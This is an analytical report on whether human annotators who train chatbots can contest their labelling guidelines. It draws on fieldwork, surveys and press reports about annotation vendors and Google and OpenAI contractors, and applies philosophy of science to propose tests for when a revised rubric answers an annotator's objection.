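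*Let Guidelines Guide You* points out that two annotators may choose the same label while relying on different definitions, so agreement can also conceal different readings of the guideline. One annotator might choose answer A because it sends the user to a doctor, and another because it contains no treatment advice. They would disagree about an answer that sends the user to a doctor but also gives treatment advice.

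Comparing AI judges with human experts is a better check, but it has a similar limit. The experts rated under particular instructions, so if a revised rubric brings the judges closer to those ratings, it reproduces the experts' answers to the old question more faithfully. An annotator who thinks that question was wrong has no reason to be satisfied, and a separate test is needed to determine whether the revision addresses the objection.

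Accepting an objection can even lower agreement. In the earlier calculation, annotators split nine to one under the referral rule and eight to two under the revised one, so the share of annotator pairs that agreed would fall from 80% to 64%. A developer who judged rubrics only by agreement would consider the change a failure and might restore the old rule.

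## Workforces that cannot contest the instructions

In most of the projects described so far, someone who could change the rules at least asked for comments on them. Many annotators have no contact with such a person. They work for a vendor, following instructions from a client they do not know, and their contracts may forbid them to discuss the work. The evidence about them comes mainly from fieldwork, surveys and press interviews, which show how annotators deal with a rule but seldom who wrote it or why.

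### Categories that nobody questioned

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that labeled images for clients. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 annotators, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them salaries at the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers. Almost all its workers were refugees from the Middle East, and it paid them per picture or sometimes per annotation. The researchers held 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin.

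Both companies had a process for handling questions. In Buenos Aires, a reviewer who could not answer an annotator's question took it to the team leader, then to a quality analyst, and finally to a contact at the client, who made the final decision. One reviewer recalled being certain that she had understood a client's instructions until the client rejected the team's work, when she concluded that she had been wrong. She probably had misunderstood what the client wanted, but nobody in this chain was responsible for asking whether what the client wanted was right.

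Annotators on a project in Sofia had several reasons to object to the work. The client wanted them to label faces in what looked like people's private photographs, to train facial recognition for mobile phones. It sent the rules in a short email. Annotators had to mark each person as male or female, assign an age group, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The age groups overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be a girl or a woman. The ethnicity list had no separate label for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from.

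An annotator could have questioned the age groups and disputed the ethnicities, but Ali, the annotator who managed the project, recalled that nobody had asked him about it. He and the others found the labels obvious.

Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that people then accept as natural. Annotators hardly ever questioned the categories. They assumed that clients knew best because clients knew the product, and that whoever pays for labels has the right to decide what they mean.

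The silence could have other causes. In most cases the labels probably matched what the annotators saw. Many of them spoke limited English, which would have made it hard to argue with a client's email or criticize it in an interview. The company's founder had proposed the interviewees, so they may have been careful about what they said.

At least some people above the annotators saw a problem, but the vendor had commercial reasons not to raise it with clients. The founder called the project one of her most controversial, but thought clients would not spend time or money on such concerns. An intern assessing the company's social impact suspected that clients preferred a vendor that "doesn't ask too many questions". She also thought the company lacked the words to explain the difficulties with race and gender categories to its workers.

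Annotators also often didn't know what the labels were for, which they would need to know to dispute a guideline. On another project, Ali briefed the team, answered questions on Slack and checked outlines of damage on photographs of cars without knowing what the client was building. The founder had only a rough idea. An annotator who doesn't know which system will be trained on her labels can hardly argue that a rule will do harm, whereas the annotator in the burn example can at least picture the person who will read the answer.

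In one case, annotators in Buenos Aires had no client categories to follow. A large company was testing several vendors and asked each to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station. The team chose five categories, then added others that annotators suggested, such as pick-ups and semi-trucks. But a contract depended on the result, so the quality analyst described the work as guessing what the client would value. The freedom also made the annotators uncomfortable. They worked to short deadlines and found clear rules a relief, so they did not always want to resist strict guidelines.

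### Which instructions a vendor will dispute

Some vendors do argue with clients about one kind of instruction. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed two annotation centres in India for 160 hours between June and August 2022. They talked with 30 annotators, 8 team leads and 7 managers, and held 9 longer interviews with senior staff. The centres' projects included matching products for price comparisons and checking bills from cashierless shops.

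Before a new type of task began, annotators tried it for about an hour, and managers used the results to propose an hourly target, so annotators' experience directly informed the negotiations with clients. On one mapping project, the trial suggested a target of 50 tasks an hour, while the client expected 60 to 70. Managers disputed the higher figure and told clients that nobody can keep up the pace of the first hour all day, but clients had the final say.

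A vendor has much more reason to dispute the pace of work than the meaning of a label, because an impossible target exhausts its staff and makes it look incompetent. The managers who pushed back on targets were also trying to win more work from the same clients, and one such relationship had grown from 5 annotators in 2012 to more than 1,500. Complaining that the client's categories are misguided would put that growth at risk without benefiting the vendor.

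Annotators had their own reasons to stay quiet. When a quality checker changed a label, it counted as an error for the original annotator. Errors and speed counted towards a performance score from 1 to 4, along with a "goodwill" score for qualities such as compliance, flexibility and not taking unplanned leave. If the burn annotator chose answer B at a centre like this, a checker would change it to A and record an error. If she kept complaining about the rule, her goodwill score could fall too.

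The scoring also discouraged queries. An annotator called Teju could not tell whether a product was a film or a game, and neither could the colleagues she asked. One of them advised her to skip the task, because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. This was sensible advice for Teju, but the client wanted people on the project because its software could not settle such cases. Pradhan and colleagues had paid annotators to find pictures that the instructions did not settle, whereas these annotators found similar cases during their work and had good reason not to report them.

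### Rejected work and the missing reply

On crowdsourcing platforms, requesters can also refuse to pay. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on these platforms and links three problems: unclear instructions often cause work to fail, requesters reject the failed work without paying, and workers have no feedback channel for clearing up the confusion. Some platforms let requesters keep work they have rejected. Requesters can also, without penalty, block workers who offer feedback.

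An annotator who finds a rule unclear risks her pay if she guesses and her access to future work if she complains. Asking about the rule also takes unpaid time. In one survey that Díaz and colleagues cite, workers already spent 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, partly on looking for tasks.

They also write that 94% of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid for it. They take this figure from Berg's *Income Security in the On-Demand Economy* (2016), which used a late 2015 survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Crowdflower. A 2017 survey by the International Labour Organization gave a similar result. According to VoxEU, nearly nine in ten crowdworkers had had work rejected without pay.

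Both surveys predate the large-scale rating of chatbot answers. They count anyone who has ever had work rejected, including workers who lost a few cents once in several years, and some of the rejections were probably deserved. The surveys are good evidence that rejection was a normal part of the job, but they don't measure how many workers disagreed with the instructions.

Díaz and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a dataset should answer a list of questions about how it was made, including which channels annotators had for communication and how these affected the labels. They illustrate the list with an invented dataset of offensive tweets, whose developers pay at least $25 an hour and give annotators a free-text box. The developers use comments from the pilot to clarify the instructions, but they drop the comments from the published data because most annotators in the main study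 leave the box blank. Even in this example, which is meant to show good practice, the published data would not show whether anyone had used the box to dispute the task.

### A rule against skipping

Teju could skip the task that confused her, but in December 2024 Google took that option away from people who rated answers from its chatbot Gemini. They worked through GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi. Charles Rollet reported in TechCrunch that they were previously supposed to skip a request if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guideline, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

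One contractor objected in internal correspondence that TechCrunch saw, writing that they had thought skipping was meant to make ratings more accurate by passing the task to someone better qualified. This was a dispute rather than a query, because the contractor was objecting that the new rule defeated the purpose of the old one.

Google responded through a spokesperson, who told TechCrunch that raters also comment on style, format and other factors, and that their ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms but together help it measure how well its systems work. The first point is a reasonable defence of part of the rule, since a person with no medical training can judge whether an answer about a disease is readable. The second is less reassuring, because if people who cannot spot an error rate an answer highly, Google will get a false picture of its system's accuracy, whether or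 not it also trains on the ratings.

The contractor was right to worry if Google ignored the notes, but if Google used them to discount the ratings on accuracy and keep those on style, the new rule could have produced more information than skipping did.

It is unclear whether the rule later changed. In September 2025, the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its vendors, published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American annotators. The study describes the new rule and mentions no reversal. But it relies on the TechCrunch article for the rule, so it does not show that the rule was still in force nine months later.

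In the same study, an annotator who worked for a GlobalLogic subcontractor described a model that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. The annotator knew that this advice was completely false. Someone who did not know, and who had to rate the parts they understood, might have given the answer good marks for its tone.

### American annotators in 2025

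AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 annotators and other data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the survey on union members, then shared it through social media and workers' networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, and the union wants to represent these workers, so the percentages describe the respondents and are not reliable estimates for the whole workforce. The interviews are more useful here because they show how particular obstacles worked.

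Only 14% of respondents found their employers' standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. An annotator who cannot find out why her work failed has trouble even asking about it, and she may need to dispute a rule she has never seen.

Time limits made this worse. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. One annotator at Telus said that the company paid only for the estimated time, so ten minutes on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, a rate that other Telus annotators mentioned, those ten minutes would earn about $1.17, or $7 an hour. Anyone who stopped to write a careful objection to a rule would not be paid for that time.

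Some platforms let annotators appeal, but only against individual ratings. A former annotator at Outlier, an online platform for training AI, had expertise in business and had to appeal when a reviewer without that expertise marked their work down. Managers often advised annotators not to appeal and to raise their average by completing more tasks instead. This saved everyone time, but it also meant that if ten annotators lost marks over the same bad rule, each would make up the marks on other tasks without challenging the rule.

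An annotator could also lose access to work altogether. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Another Outlier annotator was suspended for three months for violating community guidelines, and suspected that software had flagged the account by mistake. Support sent what looked like an automated reply, and the annotator regained access only because a manager who liked them took up the case. An annotator who had annoyed her manager with complaints could not count on that help.

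GlobalLogic employed some annotators itself and others through at least seven subcontractors that acted as staffing firms. A complaint from a subcontracted annotator might have to pass through the subcontractor and GlobalLogic before anyone at Google saw it. IBM's external annotators had only one representative between them and the researchers, but the researchers still never heard a complaint about the tutorials.

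The instructions still changed. A fact checker in Florida complained that three or four revisions in quick succession had wasted hundreds of hours of work, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The complaint is a reason not to treat frequent changes to a guideline as a sign that annotators have influence, since the people who used these instructions experienced the revisions as another burden.

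### OpenAI's contractors in 2026

For InstructGPT, OpenAI worked with about 40 contractors and answered their questions in a chat room. Some projects for OpenAI now involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media. Cox spoke to three contractors on such projects, two of whom worked for Mercor, the vendor that advises its customers to keep a clarification tracker. In one OpenAI project, Project Lily, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge, among other things, whether the chatbot flattered the user.

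The contractors were not allowed to use AI for their work, and vendors dismissed people who did. The rule is easy to defend because OpenAI is paying for human judgment. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that Cox's article contains no detailed reply from OpenAI.

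Reviewers enforced the rule in a way that left little room for a defence. Under their instructions, they were not to use detection software, which was considered unreliable, but to judge the overall pattern from signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. They were also not to explain their suspicions to the annotator, since that would help people avoid detection. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also means that an honest annotator who writes quickly and likes dashes would not learn what she had to disprove. One contractor showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work, but that contractor admitted using AI, so the case is not evidence of a false accusation.

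Cox does not report whether these projects had a tracker or another place to raise disputes. Contractors had Slack channels where they asked one another for advice, often about whether a piece of work looked like AI. The article therefore does not show that OpenAI's current contractors cannot object to a rule. It does document how quickly a vendor can remove them and that they were not permitted to speak to the press. Some assignments reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, so low pay was not always part of the problem.

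Annotators on Google's models have described the opposite instruction. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated answers for GlobalLogic, recalled being told to ask Gemini when he did not know something, so that he could finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. An annotator could reasonably object that a ban on translation software shuts out capable people who write in a second language, or that checking Gemini's answers against Gemini is pointless. In both cases, the person who could reconsider the rule works for a different company from the annotator.

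### What annotators do instead

The burn annotator would probably follow the referral rule and keep her objection to herself, which protects her income. A colleague with a skip button might avoid medical questions, as Teju avoided the film that might have been a game. In the union's survey, more than 60% of respondents who worked to time estimates said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short. To the developer, a task skipped for lack of time looks the same as one skipped in protest.

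She might also leave, but her replacement would start with the same guideline. The survey respondents had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and only 21% had stayed for more than three. Layoffs are common in this work and many contracts are short, so these figures do not show how many people left over an instruction.

A few annotators may turn to sabotage. A fourth contractor told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one on projects for various AI companies. The contractor mentioned feeling guilty about this kind of work and did not complain about any particular rule, so this looks more like an objection to the job as a whole. They doubted the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating answers too.

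One vote barely moves the scores in a large pool, but a group could move them more. If the better answer has 90% of the votes and a tenth of the workforce starts always choosing the worse one, its lead in score falls from 2.20 to 1.45. If that tenth chooses at random, the lead falls to 1.82. These figures assume that every annotator labels the pair. When each pair has only one annotator, as most did for InstructGPT, a saboteur decides every pair she receives. Either way, she weakens the good rules along with the bad ones, and the developer doesn't learn which rule, if any, she objects to.

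Leaks to journalists carry more information. The dispute over skipping became public, and drew a reply from Google, only because someone showed the correspondence to TechCrunch. But journalists need stories that interest readers, and a poorly worded rule about first aid might not. Sources also take a serious risk. Cox withheld the contractors' names, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity kept most of their interviewees anonymous to protect them from retaliation. Both groups want annotators to be able to raise concerns publicly without breaching non-disclosure agreements.

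### Appeals and collective bargaining

Outside pressure has produced some standards for fairer treatment. According to Raconteur, a business magazine, the research project Fairwork scores online platforms out of ten on criteria that include communication and a way to appeal against punitive action. Such an appeal would matter to an annotator who lost her account for choosing answer B, but the person hearing it could restore the account on the grounds that the penalty was too harsh and leave the referral rule unchanged.

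Crowdworkers have built their own tools to make up for the lack of a reply. Turkopticon, a browser add-on, lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk review requesters and warn one another about those who give unclear instructions or reject work unfairly. These warnings may pressure requesters by driving some workers away, but they don't give workers a part in rewriting the task. A 2015 study of Dynamo, a platform where the same workforce could plan joint campaigns, counted 22 ideas for action and two active campaigns.

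The Alphabet Workers Union-CWA has come closer to asking for a say over the work itself. With TechEquity, it calls for clear evaluation standards, better training and feedback, and fair, independent and quick appeals. So far it has won gains in pay and conditions. In 2023, people who rated Google's search results won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. In 2024, Google Help workers at the vendor Accenture negotiated a contract that guaranteed remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. Raters at GlobalLogic are still campaigning for standard pay, paid leave and job security, and allege retaliation for speaking out.

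These gains could still make it easier to object. An annotator with notice and severance pay has less to fear from an irritated manager, and one whose employer does not track her keystrokes can take a few minutes to write down what is wrong with a rule. But a union that bargains only with the vendor cannot win a right to change the guideline, because the vendor does not own it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want the technology companies, which do own the guidelines, to share legal responsibility as employers and take part in the negotiations.

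## When a changed rubric counts as uptake of the objection

A developer can change its guideline after an annotator complains and still leave her complaint unanswered. It may have edited a different rule, or changed the rule she objected to for an unrelated reason. It can also answer her complaint well without changing the rule. Telling these cases apart requires an account of what a proper response to criticism involves. Philosophers of science have worked on this for decades, because scientists also have to decide which objections deserve an answer.

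### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino holds in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that data alone never settle which hypothesis is right, and that scientists need background assumptions to connect data to hypotheses. Her *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004) gives the example of a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes rather than being by-products of them. People who share an assumption seldom notice it, so someone who doesn't share it may have to point it out.

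Annotators' labels similarly depend on an assumption. In the burn example, nine votes for answer A are evidence that A is better only if the referral rule is a good guide to which answer is better; otherwise, they show only that nine people can follow the rule.

Longino thinks that criticism can keep individual bias from settling such assumptions, provided that a community meets four conditions:

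- **Venues.** The community has publicly recognized places for criticizing evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- **Uptake.** The community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs and theories change over time in response to criticism.
- **Public standards.** Critics can appeal to recognized standards to show why a criticism matters to the community's goals. They can also criticize a standard, while holding other standards, goals or values constant.
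- **Equality of intellectual authority.** Agreement comes from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters.

Longino's equality condition allows people's authority on a subject to vary with their training and past record, and she later calls it "tempered equality". An annotator need not have as much say as a physician over how to treat burns, but her manager could not dismiss what she knows about living far from a clinic just because she is a contractor.

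OpenAI's chat room was something like a venue for raising objections, and a written guideline is a public standard for annotators who can read it. Equality is much harder to achieve at work. Annotators usually follow a rule because they are paid to, so their compliance is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted the rule after a free discussion.

Conditions for scientific communities may not belong in a workplace. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that Longino's account ultimately relies on a form of political liberalism, although Longino defends it mainly by its benefits for knowledge. A vendor's annotators have taken a job rather than joined a community of equals, so a developer that treats them as employees breaks no promise to them.

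The conditions still help in judging what the developer claims about its model. If the developer says the model gives better answers because people judged them better, the claim is weaker when nobody could challenge the standard of "better".

### Answering a criticism without accepting it

Some of Longino's wording suggests that uptake requires change. In 1996 she wrote that a community's beliefs and theories "must change over time", and in 2004 she described uptake as "response and change". Two annotators may want opposite changes to the same rule, so uptake can't require a developer to revise a rule whenever somebody objects to it, even though these phrases could mean that if taken alone.

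Other passages support a more moderate reading. Longino writes that people do not have to abandon a background assumption just because a critic shows that it is contingent or lacks firm support. They need only acknowledge this and hold the assumption with less confidence, unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's values, goals or other assumptions. *On the Social Nature of Objectivity* (Eigi, 2015) discusses a 1990 passage in which Longino asks community members to pay attention to criticism and keep their shared assumptions "logically sensitive to it". In Eigi's summary, people must defend, modify or abandon the assumptions that critics expose.

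A single objection calls for an answer, which can be a reasoned defence of the existing rule. Over many objections, it matters whether the rules ever change. A developer that has rejected 200 disputes and never revised a rule might have been right every time, but its annotators would have good reason to suspect that no dispute could succeed.

Philosophers also disagree about who has to be responsive. Eigi describes two readings of uptake from the philosopher Justin Biddle. The first requires most members of a community to be open to criticism, while the second requires the community as a whole to respond, even if some members do not. An annotator's manager may ignore every complaint, but the developer can still respond well if the annotator can take the dispute to someone else. If all the annotator's messages have to go through that manager, the outcome depends on his attitude on either reading.

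Even willing listeners can misunderstand an objection. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, describe "misidentified dissent", in which people treat a discussion as a clash of positions without working out what kind of disagreement is behind it. A manager who thinks the burn annotator misread the referral rule will patiently explain it again. He thinks they disagree about how to answer the question, when she objects to the question itself.

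King and colleagues add that a discussion can be constructive even if nobody changes position, for instance because it shows where the disagreement comes from. If the manager and the annotator learn that one is worried about users who put off treatment and the other about users who cannot get any, they can at least argue about the same thing.

### When the purpose of a rule is in dispute

Longino's condition on public standards causes trouble for an annotator who rejects the purpose of a rule. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism*, finds two principles in her work that conflict:

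- **Openness of goals.** Critics may challenge a community's goals, and the community must respond by defending or revising them.
- **Relevance to goals.** A community has a duty to respond to a criticism if and only if the criticism is relevant to its goals.

The relevance principle is sensible in most discussions. Lari's example is an economic model that leaves out the psychology behind firms' prices, which is no fault if the model is only meant to predict how prices will react to lower demand. But somebody who rejects a goal is not helping anyone to reach it, so under the relevance principle she loses the right to an answer that she has under the openness principle.

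Lari finds the conflict in a real dispute in economics, where some feminist economists argue that the mainstream's goals are too narrow. They want mainstream economists to study everything societies do to meet people's needs, including unpaid care, and to use interviews and fieldwork for what standard methods miss. Mainstream economists mostly define their discipline by its methods, such as formal models of people who make the best choice available to them. Lari finds that they have often stated this view but hardly ever argued against the critics, and he doesn't count stating disagreement as a response. Yet under the relevance principle they would not owe the critics a response, because the proposed research would take time away from their existing goals.

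The burn annotator could face the same problem. Suppose the purpose of the referral rule is to stop the chatbot from giving treatment advice, and she complains that this purpose leaves some users without help. Her manager replies that her complaint is irrelevant because the project is about avoiding treatment advice, but that is the purpose she is objecting to.

Lari resolves the conflict by separating two levels of discussion. At the first level, people take a goal as given and ask whether their methods serve it, so the relevance principle applies. At the second level, they ask whether the goal is worth pursuing, so the openness principle applies. A criticism at the second level is relevant if it appeals to values that people widely accept as appropriate for science in general, such as producing knowledge that benefits society. A proposal belongs to the second level if accepting it would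 change the goal, even if critics don't mention the goal explicitly and the proposal looks like a suggestion about methods or wording.

A relevant criticism can still be wrong. Lari wants critics to consider whether the community could pursue the new goal effectively, whether others would do it better, and what the community would have to give up. Economists might reply that other social sciences are a better home for qualitative research. A developer might reply that first aid is a job for emergency services, but it would have to consider whether users a day's journey from a clinic can reach those services. Lari also limits the duty to respond. Critics should not keep repeating a point after an adequate answer, and the work of answering should not fall unfairly on a few people.

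Applying this to a company takes an extra step, because there is no agreed list of goals for chatbots in general. The best substitute is probably the aims the developer has adopted. For example, an annotator on the InstructGPT project could have argued that a rule against first aid conflicted with OpenAI's own criterion of helpfulness. If a company admitted that it cared only about legal liability, an annotator would have to appeal directly to users' interests, which the company might not accept as a reason.

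The annotator can also object to both the rule and its purpose. When she says "This rule should keep users safe, but their burns may get worse on the way to a clinic," she accepts the purpose and criticizes the rule as a means. She rejects the purpose if she adds, "Avoiding liability should not come before helping the user." Starting with safety may help her persuade her manager, because he already shares that goal, but he may then make an exception for burns and never consider her wider complaint.

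### From an objection to a revised question

Longino and Lari write about science. To apply their ideas to a rubric, one needs an argument like this:

1. The annotator objects to the question, not to other people's answers.
2. If the developer counts her label, it adds one more answer to the same question.
3. The rubric states the question.
4. So if the developer revises the rubric because of her objection, this is uptake at the level of the question.

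Whether an annotator's objection concerns the question itself depends partly on how much the guideline specifies. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that OpenAI's instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left contractors to guess whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own. Under such a broad instruction, an annotator who chooses answer B because she finds it more helpful is simply answering the question.

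The referral rule is more specific, but the annotator may still not be objecting to what its author meant. The rule favours the answer that sends the user to a professional, and both answers do so. If its author never intended to penalize first aid, the reviewers have misread the rule, and a short note to them might give the annotator what she wants. Before anyone revises the rule, somebody should ask her what she objects to and ask the author what the rule is for.

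Her label doesn't change the question she was asked. One vote has little effect in a large pool, as the earlier calculation showed, but the main issue is that voting against the rule doesn't require anyone to reconsider it. If most annotators ignored the rule and answer B won, the model might change, but the next annotators would receive the same instruction. Similarly, when a jury acquits someone because it dislikes a law, the law stays in force.

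Very open questions are an exception. Coyne suggests that when annotators only have to say which output they prefer, the task can be understood as letting them decide. An annotator who values first aid can then fully express this by choosing B, and counting her vote is a real response to her view. The premise therefore holds only where the guideline imposes a criterion that the annotator rejects.

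The rubric is only part of what annotators respond to, so the premise that it states the question is too strong. Coyne cites survey research in which tiny differences in wording substantially changed people's answers. He contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with questions about whether the system should be able to produce an output at all. An annotator who thinks the policy is bad could answer these questions in opposite ways even if the criteria stayed the same.

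The answer format also matters, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment suggested, and so does the developer's choice of material. Annotators cannot apply a new rule for users far from a clinic if no request in the batch mentions that the user is far from one, and they cannot reward first aid if neither candidate answer contains it.

The rubric states the criteria, which are only one part of the question. Changing it can therefore answer the burn annotator's objection, which is to a criterion. It doesn't help a colleague who objects to having to choose between two bad answers, because he needs a "neither" option or better candidate answers.

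The original premise is closer to true when criteria are detailed. Coyne observes that the principles in Constitutional AI are specific enough to contain some of the designers' preferences, whereas a broad criterion such as avoiding harm contains hardly any. A detailed rubric specifies most of what an AI judge is asked to decide, although the judge's other instructions and the scoring scale still matter.

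A revision counts as uptake when it is made because of the objection. A change that the critic wanted may have another cause. Lari notes that economics has moved in some directions that feminist economists close to the mainstream favour, but arguably not in response to them. Similarly, a developer might revise its rubric to allow first aid advice because a competitor's chatbot gives better medical advice. Users with burns would benefit just as much, whatever the reason for the change. But the annotator who objected would still have no answer, and the next person with a good objection could not count on a similar coincidence.

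An objection can also cause a revision without persuading anyone. Managers might change a rule to quiet a persistent complainer, or reword it to make it harder to dispute. A revision counts as uptake only if managers made it because they took the annotator's reasons seriously.

### Five tests for a response

These corrections lead to five tests, which are new to this report. Longino, Lari and Coyne do not state them, and the tests have no track record on real projects.

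1. **The change touches the disputed rule.** If the annotator objected to the answer format or the choice of prompts, it has to touch that instead. A new version number is not enough, so one has to compare the old and new text.
2. **The objection caused the change.** The dispute should appear in the record before the decision, with a link between them. It need not be the only cause, but managers should be able to say what it contributed.
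3. **The annotator receives reasons.** These have to address her argument, whether or not the developer accepts it. A notice of the change is not enough. The reasons Google gave TechCrunch for its rule against skipping would count only if they also reached the contractors who objected.
4. **Later training data follow the change.** The developer has to drop, redo, mark or outweigh the labels made under the old rule. The test concerns the data and not the model's behaviour, because many other parts of training also affect behaviour.
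5. **The purpose of the rule was open, not only its wording.** Somebody with the power to change the purpose has to have considered doing so.

Openness is the hardest to check, because a developer can claim afterwards that it considered everything. A developer gives better evidence of openness by discussing the purpose in its reasons than by saying in general terms that feedback is welcome, and the evidence is stronger still if an earlier objection changed a purpose.

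Refusing to change the rubric leaves its text and the training data as they were, so the tests for those do not apply. The relevant tests are whether anyone seriously considered the objection, whether the annotator received reasons, and whether the purpose was open.

The tests protect different people. If a developer changes the rule and the data without explaining why, users get better answers, but annotators don't learn whether speaking up is worthwhile. If the developer gives an annotator excellent reasons but still trains on the old labels, she may be satisfied, but users get the same answers as before.

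### Three responses to the burn annotator

Suppose the annotator disputes the referral rule and proposes her replacement, which rewards safe first steps as well as a referral. Her managers could respond in three ways.

They could keep the rule and add an example in which answer B loses because it puts treatment before the referral. This would help annotators apply the rule consistently, like the resolved cases in Pradhan and colleagues' picture tasks. Her message prompted the edit, and the edit concerns the rule she objected to, but it answers a question she did not ask. If the example showed B winning instead, it could change what annotators reward as much as a new rule would. Whether an example revises the rule therefore depends on which answers it favours.

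They could **replace the rule** with her proposal. This is uptake if they do so because of her argument, tell her so and deal with the old labels. The case would be weaker if they were already planning the change when she wrote, or if they adopted her text but told reviewers to keep marking B down, because reviewers would then not be following the written rule.

Or they could send a **reasoned refusal**. They might write that the chatbot can't see a burn, that it may mistake a serious injury for a minor one, and that users given treatment steps may put off seeking care. They would also have to address her point about people who cannot reach a clinic quickly. They might answer that such users are too few to justify the risk to everyone else, and that they will reconsider if anyone can show otherwise. She might find this unconvincing, but she could dispute the estimate, which she couldn't do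 if they wrote only "This is our policy."

| Test | Added example against B | Replaced rule | Reasoned refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the disputed rule | Yes, but only how to apply it | Yes | No change to check |
| Objection was the cause | Yes | Only if the record or the managers can show it | It prompted the review |
| Reasons for the annotator | Only what the rule means | Yes, if managers explain the decision | Yes |
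| Later data follow | Yes, and they favour A more consistently | Only if managers deal with the old labels | No change to check |
| Purpose was open | No | Yes, if managers reconsidered it | Yes, if someone could have changed it |

The refusal can therefore be a better response to her objection than the added example, even though it leaves the guideline unchanged. Someone who looked only at the change log would conclude that the added example was the better response.

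### What annotators are there to do

A developer and an annotator may agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the response was good enough, because they have different ideas of the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think a label is wrong, they have no reason not to overrule it.
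- **Evidence.** Annotators tell the designers something they could not otherwise be sure of, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. It would be irrational to ignore them, even when the designers disagree.
- **Authority.** Annotators have some right to decide because of who they are, not because they are likely to be correct. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has such a right. A random or representative group might, if the developer agreed to it.

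Suppose the managers replace the referral rule, give the annotator their reasons and drop the old labels, and the revision therefore passes all five tests. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the revision is good as long as it states what the designers now want. The annotator helped them find this out, but they were free to ignore her and did not owe her reasons. Coyne puts InstructGPT and OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit summaries in this category because the researchers openly aimed to match their own judgments.

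If annotators provide evidence about facts, the new rule also has to be correct. The annotator can tell the managers that some people live a day from a clinic, but this does not establish which first-aid steps are safe. Adopting her wording without asking a clinician would be kind to her but would mishandle the evidence. If the managers want to know what the community prefers, they need to hear from many more people, because her objection gives only one person's view.

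If annotators have authority, the revision falls short because the managers still made the decision, however good their reasons. They would have to let a representative group choose the rule, or at least accept its verdict. If that group voted to keep the referral rule, managers who adopted the annotator's proposal anyway would be overruling the people they had agreed to follow.

Coyne recommends choosing a role based on the kind of standard that applies. He treats the correct dose of a medicine as a matter for evidence, because there is a fact to find and developers are no better placed to find it. For a chatbot's tone, he favours extension. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, either extension or authority may be appropriate. He also advises developers to separate different kinds of judgment, even though this requires more computation.

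The referral rule mixes several kinds of question. Clinicians can judge whether cool water is safe for a burn, and people who live far from clinics can judge whether a referral with no other advice helps them. How much medical risk a company should accept is closer to a policy decision. If the managers split the rule into these questions, they could accept the annotator's evidence about distance without letting her decide how much risk to accept.

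Developers should also describe the result accurately. Coyne warns of "misattribution", in which a developer's public account gives annotators a larger role than they had. If a developer keeps control but says it deferred to annotators, it can appear less responsible for harmful outputs. A developer that selects annotators for agreement with its researchers can truthfully say that it revised the rubric because an annotator gave it a good reason to, but it cannot present the revision as the public's decision.

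### The developer's right to set the task

A developer could object that it pays for the labels and is entitled to decide what it wants. Coyne partly supports this, because companies have an interest in their reputation, and perhaps in free speech, when users interact with their models. He thinks this favours extension fairly strongly for style and helpfulness, and to some extent elsewhere. Extension also keeps responsibility with the developer, which makes it easier to hold someone accountable when a chatbot causes harm.

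For many rules, this settles the matter. If a company wants a cheerful chatbot, an annotator who prefers a neutral one has no strong claim to a detailed reply. Explaining the choice might improve morale, but the company wouldn't wrong anyone by refusing to discuss it.

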